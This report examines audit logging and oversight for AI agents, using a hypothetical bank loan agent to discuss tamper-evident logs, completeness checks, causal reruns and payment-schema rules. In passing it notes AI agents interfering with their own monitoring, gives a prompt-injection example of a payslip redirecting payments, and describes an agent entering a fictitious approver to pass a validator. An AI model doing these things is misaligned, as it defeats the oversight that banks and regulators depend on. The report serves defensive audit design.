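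The European draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. The international text had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026. An earlier version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), states that a log entry "can include" a time, a source, an event code, the content and a severity level. Standards use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements, so this part of the draft doesn't oblige anyone to record these items. Logging must make it possible to link several events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

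A later clause does list required information. In VDE's summary, this is mostly error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. An engineer needs these to repair a broken system, but a loan refusal may involve no error.

The draft's documentation rules require providers to explain and justify how they decided which events to log, and to describe the structure of their log data. A supervisor could read the software firm's justification before the first loan decision and object if it did not cover individual refusals.

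### When a record can settle a question

Even a long log may not contain what an auditor needs to know. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure, applied to that record, gives the right answer in every case the question covers. No procedure can do this if two of those cases would leave identical records but require different answers.

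Janssen concludes that the record must sort events into the categories the law uses, such as health data or an external recipient. Janssen calls this typing. The record must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one document draws on another, or that a permission was still valid when someone used it. Janssen applies the test to four findings, most of which could come up at the bank.

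The log shows that the loan agent sent a message at 10:41. To determine whether protected data left the bank, the auditor also needs to know what kind of data the message contained and whether the recipient was outside the bank. If the rented model runs on the AI company's servers, this question arises with every application.

**Could a human have intervened?** The log records a refusal at 10:42:10 and a letter to the applicant at 10:42:13, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop the letter or whether that person knew they had three seconds to do so.

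An information barrier fails if information from a restricted source reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. A log that only lists separate actions doesn't show where the information went.

**Was delegated authority valid when used?** Suppose a bank let its agent decide alone on loans of up to €20,000, then cut the limit to €10,000 on 1 March. On 3 March the agent refuses a loan of €15,000. To tell whether the agent was allowed to make that decision alone, the auditor needs to know the limit, the date it was changed and when the change took effect in the software.

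The criterion doesn't cover fairness or robustness, because these are properties of many decisions and no single event settles them.

### Two agents and an information barrier

Financial firms use information barriers to keep confidential knowledge, such as plans for a takeover, away from traders who could profit from it. In Janssen's example, agent A can read a "deal room" that holds confidential plans, and agent B can send messages to a trading desk. The firm permits both actions, but a breach occurs only if something A read ends up in B's messages.

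Suppose a log records only that agent A opened the takeover file at 10:02 and that agent B sent the desk a message about the target company's shares at 10:09. A may have saved a summary of the file in a shared folder and B may have copied from it, or B may have been summarising the morning's news. The log is the same either way, so an auditor can't tell from it whether there was a breach. Ten thousand more lines of permitted actions would not help, and neither would proof that nobody had altered the log.

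The auditor could settle the question from one trace if the record marked the file as confidential and the desk as off-limits, and linked the message to the summary and the summary to the file. If the firm instead defines the barrier to mean that B's messages must not vary with the takeover file's contents, the rule is a hyperproperty and the auditor has to compare runs.

With language models, the last link is hard to record. Software can easily record that B received the summary before it wrote the message, but a list of inputs doesn't show whether the summary affected the message. That requires causal attribution. The firm could avoid the problem by forbidding B to message the desk once it has received confidential material. An auditor could easily check compliance, but the rule would also block harmless messages.

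Janssen lists several routes that may leave no link. A summary may not record its sources, a tool's internal steps may not be visible, or an employee may read from one screen and type into another.

Janssen assumes a plain log with no legal categories or relations, then shows that each finding depends on the missing information. The argument is hard to dispute, but it is close to true by definition. Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' records already contain the categories and relations. Auditors can also sometimes supply the categories themselves. If the log keeps the full text of a message, anyone can see that it mentions a clinic. Recording the category at the time matters most when the bank later deletes or redacts the text.

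Janssen has designed an experiment to test how much this matters in practice. Three panels of experts in auditing, data protection and related fields would judge the same cases. The first would get only a list of actions with times and permissions, the second would also see how the events were related, and the third would get both the relations and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on the relational questions, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of the July 2026 version of the paper, Janssen had no results and had not yet recruited the panels. The criterion is useful for checking a draft list of log fields for gaps, but there is no evidence yet that it makes auditors more accurate. It is also only a necessary condition, since a record can have both features and still be false or incomplete.

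### A minimum record for one loan decision

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, starts from what an examiner would ask for. In a proof drill, an organisation has to reconstruct one recent AI-influenced decision from its records within a set time. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. The reconstruction has to show what happened, which system was running, what information the outcome relied on and where it came from, and who was responsible for reviewing the case and handling any problems afterwards.

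The table below applies this to the loan agent and adds the categories and relations that Janssen's criterion requires. The entries describe an invented loan application for €15,000.

| Field | Example entry | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case and run | Application 31187, run 1 | Which log entries belong to this decision |
| Steps | Step 4: database query, using the output of step 3 | The order of events and what fed into what |
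| Application | Form received 10:41:02, with a hash of the file | What the applicant submitted |
| Sources | Credit bureau file, fetched 10:41:15; category: credit history | What information the agent received |
| Outgoing messages | To the AI company; category: income and debts, no health data | Whether protected data left the bank |
| System in force | Model requested; model that ran; version of the instructions; approval of the last change | What was running at the time |
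| Agent's output | Refuse; confidence 0.84; reason code 12; 10:42:10 | What the agent proposed |
| Deferral checks | Score missing or below 0.90: yes; no bureau file: no; income gap above 20%: no | Whether the case had to go to a loan officer |
| Authority | Lending policy 7; limit €20,000; in force since 1 February; not revoked | Whether the agent was entitled to act |
| Human review | Officer 218, with power to override; opened the file 13:40, refused 13:52 | Whether a person could intervene, and what they did |
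| Outcome | Refusal letter sent 14:05 | Whether the officer decided before the bank told the applicant |
| Follow-up | Named owner; complaint received 2 April; corrections made | What the bank did afterwards |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file does. It lets an auditor check that the form in the archive is the one the agent read.

The distinction between the model requested and the model that ran comes from *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a record format proposed by the software company JFrog for coding agents. The distinction is useful for a rented model because the same product name may refer to different versions over time. The format requires a named owner, but listing the language models and human reviewers is optional. A company could therefore produce a valid record that omitted which model did the work and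 whether anyone checked it. For loan decisions, a regulator should make both mandatory.

The "Sources" row is more modest than the essay's proposal, which would have the file identify the inputs that "materially shaped" the outcome. The bank's software can list what the agent received but can't determine which items shaped the outcome, so requiring the bank to identify them would encourage guesswork. Similarly, the review times don't show that the officer read the file.

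The AI company holds part of the trace, so the bank and the AI company should both record the same run identifier. Otherwise the auditor may be unable to match the bank's request to the AI company's record of it.

Bouzoukas would treat a failed drill as a sign of weak controls, to be fixed and retested, not as proof of wrongdoing. That is sensible for a first failure. But if banks never faced any further consequence, they would benefit from losing awkward records, so a second failure should count as a breach.

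A drill is also a very small sample. If 5% of the bank's decisions lack a usable record, four drills a year have only about a 19% chance of including one, assuming the supervisor picks the cases. Software can check every record for empty fields, so the drill is most useful for testing whether the bank's staff can assemble the pieces and an outsider can follow the result.

### How much detail is worth keeping

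Storage is a weak objection to keeping this record. Suppose the bank handles 40,000 applications a year and keeps everything the agent read and wrote, at 5 megabytes per application. Ten years of records would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* lists what providers should record and argues that identifiers, step types and version numbers add almost nothing to the volume. The largest item on its list is the set of probabilities the model assigned to every possible next piece of text. If the agent writes 20,000 pieces per application, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100,000, and each probability takes two bytes, one application would need 4 gigabytes and a year's applications 160 terabytes. The bank could store a summary instead, and it needs these probabilities only for some methods of tracing why something happened, not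 for reconstructing what happened.

Building and maintaining the logging system probably costs more than storing its output. The CEN draft warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. Janssen predicts that adding events without legal categories or relations will improve oversight less and less, although nobody has tested this.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A full record of the loan agent's work would contain years of applicants' incomes, debts and purchases, and would be valuable to a thief. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* recommends keeping logs for as long as the technical documentation, ten years, but leaves open whether EU data-protection law would allow it. Deleting the logs after six months would protect most applicants, but anyone who discovered a problem later would no longer have the records to investigate it.

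As a compromise, the bank can keep the full text until the period for complaints has passed, and after that only the times, versions, categories and decisions. But the bank assigns the categories, and once the text is gone, nobody can check whether a message labelled "no health data" contained any. The supervisor should therefore compare a random sample of labels with the full text while it still exists. Replacing personal details with hashes does not fully protect them, because someone can recover a short value, such as an income, by hashing every likely figure until one matches. The bank can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each hash.

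Banks and software firms will also object that the records reveal trade secrets. The agent's instructions and thresholds amount to the bank's lending policy, which competitors would like to see. An applicant who knew that a 20% gap in stated income triggers a review could also exaggerate by 19%. These are good reasons not to publish the records, but they don't justify failing to keep them. The Regulatory Review's essay would allow controlled access, redaction and structured summaries, provided a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. The bank could also store each version of the instructions once, in a protected archive, and put only the version number and hash in each record.

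It is harder to impose logging duties on the AI company, because it supplies the model but is not the provider of the loan agent. Article 12 therefore doesn't require it to log the bank's decisions, and the bank has to obtain the exact model version and the shared run identifier by contract. Neither would reveal much about how the model works, so a regulator could reasonably forbid banks from using a model whose supplier refuses to provide them.

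For a new kind of agent, a list of fields fixed in advance could easily miss the events that turn out to matter. The international draft notes that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this changes over time. The European draft accordingly has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. For a loan, however, much of what an auditor needs to know is the same as it was before AI: what information the bank had, who decided, and under what authority. A regulator could require a short list of fields for lending, as Article 12(3) already does for biometric identification, and let providers add to it as they learn more. Banking supervisors may not need to wait for the standard, since the Act places the bank's logs among the records that financial-services law already governs.

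## Testing whether a log is complete and what it can prove

A bank could fill in every field a regulator requires and still give an auditor a misleading log. An employee might have edited a record afterwards, or the software might have saved nothing for some applications. Even an accurate and complete log may not show why the agent refused an applicant. An auditor should check for these problems in that order, since there is little point in asking what caused a decision if the record of it may be false.

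### Was the log altered?

Under the deferral rule, an application must go to a loan officer whenever the agent's confidence score is below 0.90. One morning the agent scores 0.84 and refuses the applicant by itself. The log contains three records:

1. 10:41, application 40212 received.
2. 10:42, agent refuses, confidence 0.84.
3. 10:43, refusal letter sent.

A hash chain links these records so that a later edit leaves a mark. The software computes each record's hash from the record's text and the previous hash together. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual formula, which in simplified form is

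hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Real hashes are long, but three characters are enough for an example. The software joins record 1 to a fixed starting value and gets 7c1. It joins record 2 to 7c1 and gets a09, then joins record 3 to a09 and gets 3f4.

Someone at the bank later changes 0.84 to 0.94 to hide the breach. An auditor who recomputes the hash of record 2 now gets e52, which doesn't match the stored a09. The culprit can replace a09 with e52, but then record 3 no longer matches, because the software computed its hash from a09. So the culprit also recomputes the hash of record 3 and replaces it with the result, b88. The chain now passes every check.

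The auditor can detect the edit only if someone outside the bank's control already holds 3f4 and can see that the chain now ends in b88. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers and concedes that it does not protect against a person with full control of the machine, who could rebuild the entire structure.

The simplest remedy is for the bank to send its latest hash to the supervisor every night. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, and the supervisor can store it without seeing any applicant's data. Each hash protects only the records made before the bank sent it, so an employee could still alter that afternoon's records until the hash is sent that night. In the system Shaw tested, up to several hundred records at a time were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint.

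To check one record against a hash chain, the auditor needs all the records after it to recompute their hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this. It combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one hash remains. In Zhang's system, proving that an entry is in a log of 10,000 takes fourteen hashes, or 448 bytes. The bank could therefore show that a complainant's record was in the log on a given date without disclosing anyone else's record.

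A regulator can't assume that agent software has any of this built in. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI agents have also interfered with the monitoring of their own behaviour, and the AI evaluator METR advised in October 2026 treating monitoring tools as security-critical. The bank should therefore keep its logs where the agent cannot change them.

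Even an untouched chain doesn't show that its entries were true when the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to the log kept by its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and then made the harness write false logs. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence that the model had never produced.

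Publishing a log's hashes on a blockchain doesn't prove that the log is accurate. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes this for agents' records, but acknowledges that it proves only that a record existed at a certain time and has not changed since. If a bank's software logs a confidence of 0.94 when the model produced 0.84, the blockchain will preserve the wrong figure.

### Is anything missing?

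A log can lose records without anyone tampering with it. Shaw studied a system that decides whether each of an agent's actions may go ahead and stores every decision in a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry slightly before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions that had already been sent out disappeared from the record. Every chain still passed verification, because losing the newest entries only made the chain shorter. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with a separate list kept by the program that had requested the decisions.

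An auditor can't find such gaps by sampling the bank's log, however large the sample, because the sample can only contain records that are in the log. For the same problem in financial audits, *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's US standard on audit sampling, directs auditors to select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can check later payments to find purchases that a company left out of its books, and shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

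For the loan agent, the right source depends on which records might be missing:

| Independent source | Missing records it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Loans paid out with no recorded decision | Every refusal |
| The credit bureau's list of queries | Decisions for which the agent fetched a credit file | Applications that failed before the query |
| The AI company's list of model calls | Cases the model processed | Cases a filter rejected before the model saw them |
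| Receipts issued by the application website | Applications made online | Applications made at a branch |

The credit bureau's list of queries is a better check on whether the bank's log is complete than records of bank transfers. Regulators worry most about refused applicants, who receive no money, so transfers can't show whether the log omits them. The bank doesn't write the bureau's list, and the bureau has its own reason to keep it accurate if it charges for each query.

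Suppose 1% of the queries on the bureau's list have no matching record in the bank's log. The auditor draws 299 queries independently and at random and looks up each one. The chance that all 299 have a match is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If the bureau answered 40,000 queries that year, 400 would have no matching record. When the list and the log are both electronic and share an identifier, a program can compare all 40,000 queries, so the auditor doesn't need to sample.

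The comparison should run in both directions, checking the bureau's list against the log to find missing records and the log against the list to find records of queries that never took place. An unmatched item still needs an explanation. Zhao describes a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and records three emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent an email by an unlogged route, or an employee may have used the account. A loan officer could likewise have queried the bureau by hand. Giving the agent its own login at the bureau would distinguish its queries from the officer's.

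Zhao also proves that an auditor who has only a company's own records can never soundly conclude that every action complied with a policy, because the records would look the same if the company had left out a violation.

Dai and colleagues measured how much an independent record helps detect alterations to a log. They kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They removed, changed or added one item in copies of the harness's own logs. They then compared the two logs mechanically, using rules fixed in advance, and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

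Careful reading was much less effective. In an earlier set of logs, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that request several tools at once, without saving the reply or the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its log looked complete but was missing tool requests.

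These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to lending. In one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the AI company's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched their second log exactly. An AI company can therefore give a bank that rents its model a record that the bank can't edit, if the bank's contract requires the company to keep one.

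### Debugging logs and audit evidence

Many of these gaps exist because engineers usually keep logs to find faults. A log with a few missing entries still serves that purpose, and missing entries are less of a nuisance than a system that stops working because it can't write to its log. Shaw notes that Open Policy Agent, a common tool for applying a company's rules in software, holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest entries when it runs out of room. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder built specifically to produce tamper-evident audit trails, but even it explicitly states that completeness is not a goal.

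Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that audit is the production of evidence for auditors, regulators and incident investigators, "not logging tagged for compliance". For loan decisions, this suggests that the agent shouldn't decide if the system can't save a record, which reverses the engineers' priority of keeping the agent running.

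The system Shaw tested normally saves each decision before sending it, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests over 70 runs, and crashed, froze or slowed down its components in most of the runs. Every decision that reached the requesting program was in the log.

This method slows the system down because it saves each customer organisation's entries one at a time, and every entry takes several exchanges with the database. On a laptop, the system could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer without long delays. That is easily fast enough for a bank with 40,000 applications a year, which receives one every 13 minutes on average. However, applicants would have to wait whenever the database was down.

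Even a complete log of decisions doesn't record what happened afterwards. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 decisions for which the requesting program never received an answer, and another 4,548 for which the answer arrived after the program's two-second deadline. Similarly, the bank might have logged a refusal but never sent a letter, so an auditor who wants to know what the bank told applicants also has to check its outgoing mail.

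Debugging logs also tend to leave out what an auditor needs to judge a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that a company followed its process from evidence that the process was adequate. In one example, a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent.

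The score and the threshold show that the software followed its rule, but not whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment. To judge the loan agent's 0.90 confidence limit, an auditor would need the analysis behind it and the name of the person who approved it, neither of which an engineer would need to fix a crash.

### What caused the outcome?

Suppose the log is genuine and complete. It shows that the agent fetched a credit file, looked up past payments and refused the loan, but the order of events doesn't reveal which step made the difference. One way to find out is to rerun the agent with one step changed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows how this can go wrong, using an invented chain of four steps that is simple enough to work out by hand. Each step produces a 1 or a 0:

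- Step A picks 1 or 0 at random, and nothing depends on it.
- Step B, which stands for retrieving information, also picks 1 or 0 at random.
- Step C is like step A.
- Step D, which stands for carrying out the action, copies B nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is 0.5 × B + 0.5 × D. B is the decisive step because it affects the outcome both directly and through D. In the original run, B and D were both 1, so the outcome was 1. To estimate a step's effect, the auditor resamples that step's choice many times, averages the outcomes and subtracts the original outcome from the average.

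The result depends on what the later steps do in the reruns. Suppose they also choose again, with fresh random numbers. When the auditor reruns B, both B and D average 0.5, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. When the auditor reruns A, B also chooses again because it comes later in the chain. The outcome again averages 0.5, so A gets the same −0.50 although it does nothing. This happens in every run of the chain, so more reruns wouldn't help.

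Alternatively, the auditor can make the later steps reuse their random numbers from the original run. Rerunning A then changes nothing, so A's effect is zero. When the auditor reruns B, D copies whatever B picks, so the outcome is 1 in half the reruns and 0 in the other half, and B's effect is −0.50.

| Step | Role | Effect with fresh random numbers | Effect with the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
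| A | Inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| B | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| C | Inert | −0.05 | 0 |
| D | Carries out the action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the random numbers separates the inert steps from the others in this run, but it fails in about one run in ten. In those runs, D is 0 when B is 1 and 1 when B is 0, so the outcome is 0.5 either way. B's direct influence and its influence through D cancel out, and its measured effect is exactly zero, the same as A's. But if the auditor holds D at its original value and reruns only B, the average outcome moves by 0.25, which shows that B does affect the outcome.

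They cancel exactly only because B and D count equally towards the outcome. The paper uses equal weights as the worst case for its method, and reports no exact zeros for B at the five other weightings tested.

To tell an inert step from a cancelled one, the auditor needs the random numbers from the original run, or a key from which software can regenerate them. The auditor can then see that D reversed B, and measure B's effect with D held fixed. The key should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. Otherwise a rerun that takes a different path will draw different random numbers, and the inert steps will again look as important as the decisive ones. According to the paper, recording the key adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but they can't add it afterwards. A bank that rents its model would need the AI company to supply this information.

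A result of zero can also mean that a fixed rule determines a step's result. If the bank's software always sends an application to an officer when the stated income is off by more than 20%, rerunning that check gives the same result every time, so its measured effect is zero even though it may have determined the application's outcome. To measure the check's influence, the auditor would have to force it to give a different result.

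Researchers also disagree about what "the cause" means. The paper compared its method, which looks for the step whose choice made the most difference to the outcome, with an earlier one that looks for the last step at which the outcome could still have changed. Over 60 runs of the chain, the new method picked B 52 times, while the earlier one always picked D. Both answers are defensible, so a regulator that requires banks to identify the step that caused a refusal should specify which definition it wants them to use.

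The four-step chain proves that these methods can mislead, but not how often they would do so with a real loan agent. The paper also describes a planned test of whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight in a live system, such as those that take longest or produce the most text, are the ones that determine decisions. The test was not run because no suitable system was available. For now, if a rule required banks to name the decisive step, they would mostly give confident guesses. The right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't require them to name it.

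### Why a rerun may not match

All of these estimates depend on rerunning the agent, but a language model may not give the same answer twice. It normally picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Even if the auditor switches this off, so that the model always picks the most likely one, the output may still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that a change in the batch or the hardware can alter the result enough to change which candidate for the next piece of text scores highest. The model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

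*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* describes a 2025 test in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to the same prompt with random sampling turned off. They got 80 different answers, which first diverged at the 103rd token (a word or part of a word). When they used software that does the arithmetic the same way regardless of how requests are batched together, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank could run such software on its own servers, but if it rents a model, the AI company decides whether to use the software.

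The AI company may also have changed the model since the decision. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes a credit experiment in which a routine update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and that model's explanation would not account for it. Han adds that keeping a rented model at the same version doesn't preserve everything else the decision depended on.

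The information the agent looks up changes too. If the auditor reruns the agent in September and it fetches a new credit file, the result shows how the bank would treat the applicant in September. To test the January decision, the auditor has to give the agent the file it received then. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone reporting a rerun state which conditions they repeated and what they compared. Two runs can reach the same decision after consulting different information, so comparing only the decisions might miss a change that matters.

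*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that the same project reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs in three finance tasks. The most capable models were consistent between 50% and 96% of the time. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly consistent, but they were right in only 20% to 42% of cases. A regulator that required loan decisions to be exactly reproducible might therefore push banks towards worse models, since even an agent that refused every applicant would meet the requirement.

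A single rerun can't prove that the log is false or that the decision was sound, whether or not its result matches the log. Reruns are more informative in large numbers. If the agent refuses an applicant in 60 of 100 reruns on the original file and approves her in 40, the auditor learns that the outcome depended heavily on chance. The bank would then have trouble explaining why the case never went to a loan officer.

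## Setting rules for interfaces and data formats

Logs and reruns help an auditor investigate decisions an agent has already made. A rule about an interface can sometimes prevent an error, such as by requiring a bank's payment system to refuse any request that doesn't name an approver. Regulators can set rules for the screens people use, the messages an agent exchanges with its tools and other agents, and the reports a company files. An auditor can check compliance with most of these rules without access to the model, often with a short program.

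### What the user sees and can do

Regulators already have experience with user interfaces. Several countries require marketing emails to let people unsubscribe, and EU data-protection law has led many websites to show consent banners. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for similar rules on AI agents, because a working button requires the developer to build the function behind it.

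They examined 22 agents, including commercial products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as well as research prototypes. Each had to be publicly available or documented in detail, interact with a user, work in several steps, and use tools or take actions. Three of the researchers divided up the systems, tried them where possible, and took screenshots of individual controls. The team then grouped the screenshots by function and arrived at six design patterns:

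- The agent shows its reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over the task.
- On sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, the agent requires the user to watch and collects less information.
- The user can set rules for the agent, such as which actions need approval.
- The user can read, correct and delete what the agent remembers.
- An agent with deep control of a computer works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and the screen shows whether the sandbox is intact.

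Suppose the bank's agent chats with applicants and stores what they tell it. A regulator could require that applicants can see and delete anything the agent has stored about them, and that deleted items no longer affect its answers. To test this, an auditor opens a trial account, mentions a second job, finds it on the memory page and deletes it. In a new conversation, the auditor asks how much the bank might lend. The bank fails if the agent still counts the second income. Even if it doesn't, the bank may have kept the item in a summary that the agent reads only occasionally, so the auditor should also search the database behind the page. Feng and colleagues worry that developers will hide such pages deep in a settings menu, which an auditor can check by counting the clicks needed to reach the page.

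The study catalogues designs but includes no user trials, so it doesn't show whether the designs help or how often people spot a mistake in an agent's plan or correct a false memory. The 22 systems aren't a random sample, and most are for coding, research or browsing, where someone is sitting at the screen. By contrast, a loan applicant may see only a letter when the agent works in the background. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning an agent displays may not match the process that produced its actions, and that a user the agent asks to watch may not be paying attention.

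One recommendation is to regulate first what developers have least reason to offer voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show whether its sandbox is intact. That priority is sensible, but a rule requiring them to show this would be one of the hardest to audit, because nobody has settled how to measure a sandbox's condition, and a poor measure could falsely reassure users.

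### Checking a payment request

When the bank grants a loan, the agent asks the payment system to send the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should be checked when an agent calls a tool, since that is when a model's plan starts to affect the outside world.

Suppose a regulator requires the payment system to refuse any request that doesn't name the loan officer who approved it. The bank's programmers could write the format in JSON Schema, a common language for specifying what a message must contain:

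```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "case":     { "type": "string" },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 20000 },
    "currency": { "const": "EUR" },
    "account":  { "type": "string" },
    "approver": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["case", "amount", "currency", "account", "approver"]
}
```

A validator is a program that compares each message with the schema. If the agent sends a request to pay €15,000 for case 31502 but leaves out the approver, the validator finds that a required field is missing and rejects the request, so the payment is not made.

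The agent tries again and enters "Officer 999" as the approver. The bank has no such officer, but the validator accepts the request because the schema requires only that the field contain text. The programmers could restrict the field to a list of real officers. The validator would then reject Officer 999, but it would still accept Officer 218, who has never seen the case.

To catch a false approval, the payment system has to check something besides the message. It could look up case 31502 in the bank's case system, which the agent can't edit, or check for a digital signature made from the officer's own account for this amount and recipient. The signature also protects against forged instructions, known as prompt injection. For example, an applicant's payslip might contain hidden text telling the agent to pay a different bank account, and the agent might obey. The resulting request would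 have the right format and come from the right agent, but the signature would not match the new bank account.

An auditor can test the rule on a copy of the payment system by sending requests with one fault each, such as a missing approver, an officer who doesn't exist, or a genuine approval for a different amount. The system should reject them all. It should accept a correct request, since a system that rejected everything would otherwise pass. The auditor also needs to check that the agent can't pay by another route.

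The schema also doesn't limit the total paid per case. It caps each payment at €20,000, but two payments of €15,000 for the same case would both pass. The bank could have the payment system keep a running total for each case. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

### Agent identifiers and shared formats

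A message should also show who sent it and which piece of work it belongs to. An agent identifier shows only the sender. Surapani and colleagues add that knowing which agent made a request doesn't establish that the agent was entitled to make it.

In a log, the case number may be more useful to an auditor than the agent's name. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check identities for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but auditors could not match those calls to the customers' cases. The developers concluded that they had to record the messages between agents as well as each call to a model. They also found that the agents used accounts with far more permissions than their tasks needed, because the company's access system was built for employees with job descriptions. This is one company's account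 of its own system, but a bank building a loan agent could easily make the same mistakes.

Existing shared formats cover some of what an auditor needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and it joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

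The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, now requires every request to include the protocol version and what the sending program can handle, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). The program "SHOULD" also identify itself, which in technical standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. A message can therefore follow the protocol without identifying the program that sent it, and none of these fields identifies a loan officer or a case. A regulator who wants that information has to require it separately.

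OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that software records about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent steps, tool calls and the amount of text processed. If every software firm used them, an auditor could search different banks' traces with the same program. But the conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release as of 21 August.

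Both formats change quickly. If a regulator had told banks in December 2025 to record MCP's session identifier, the rule would have been out of date by July, when the new version removed sessions. OpenTelemetry replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to Greptime (2026). According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, software that already used the old conventions keeps doing so by default. Two banks could therefore both follow the conventions but record their AI supplier in differently named fields, and a program that searched for only one name would wrongly report the other bank's data as missing.

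### What fixed-format reports have shown so far

The largest trial of fixed-format reporting comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a record of each decision to remove or restrict content to a public database. Each record follows a schema with 35 fields. The largest platforms also publicly report their total numbers of decisions twice a year, and since July 2025 these reports have had to follow an official template.

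*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two sources for eight platforms, using all 630 million records that the platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, and the two columns should roughly agree.

| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
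|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report has about 176 times as many actions as the database. Snapchat's report has far more own-initiative actions than the database but far fewer actions prompted by users' notices of illegal content (2,961, compared with 1,755,538 in the database).

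A record can pass a validator and still be implausible alongside the others. X filed about 220,000 records that would all pass. Nearly all described the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and nearly all stated that X had acted on the day the content appeared, without any automation.

The comparison can't establish which figure is right or why the two differ. A platform may count actions differently in its two filings, or separate teams may prepare them. The comparison also can't reveal decisions that a platform left out of both. A mismatch therefore gives a regulator reason to ask questions but does not by itself prove a breach.

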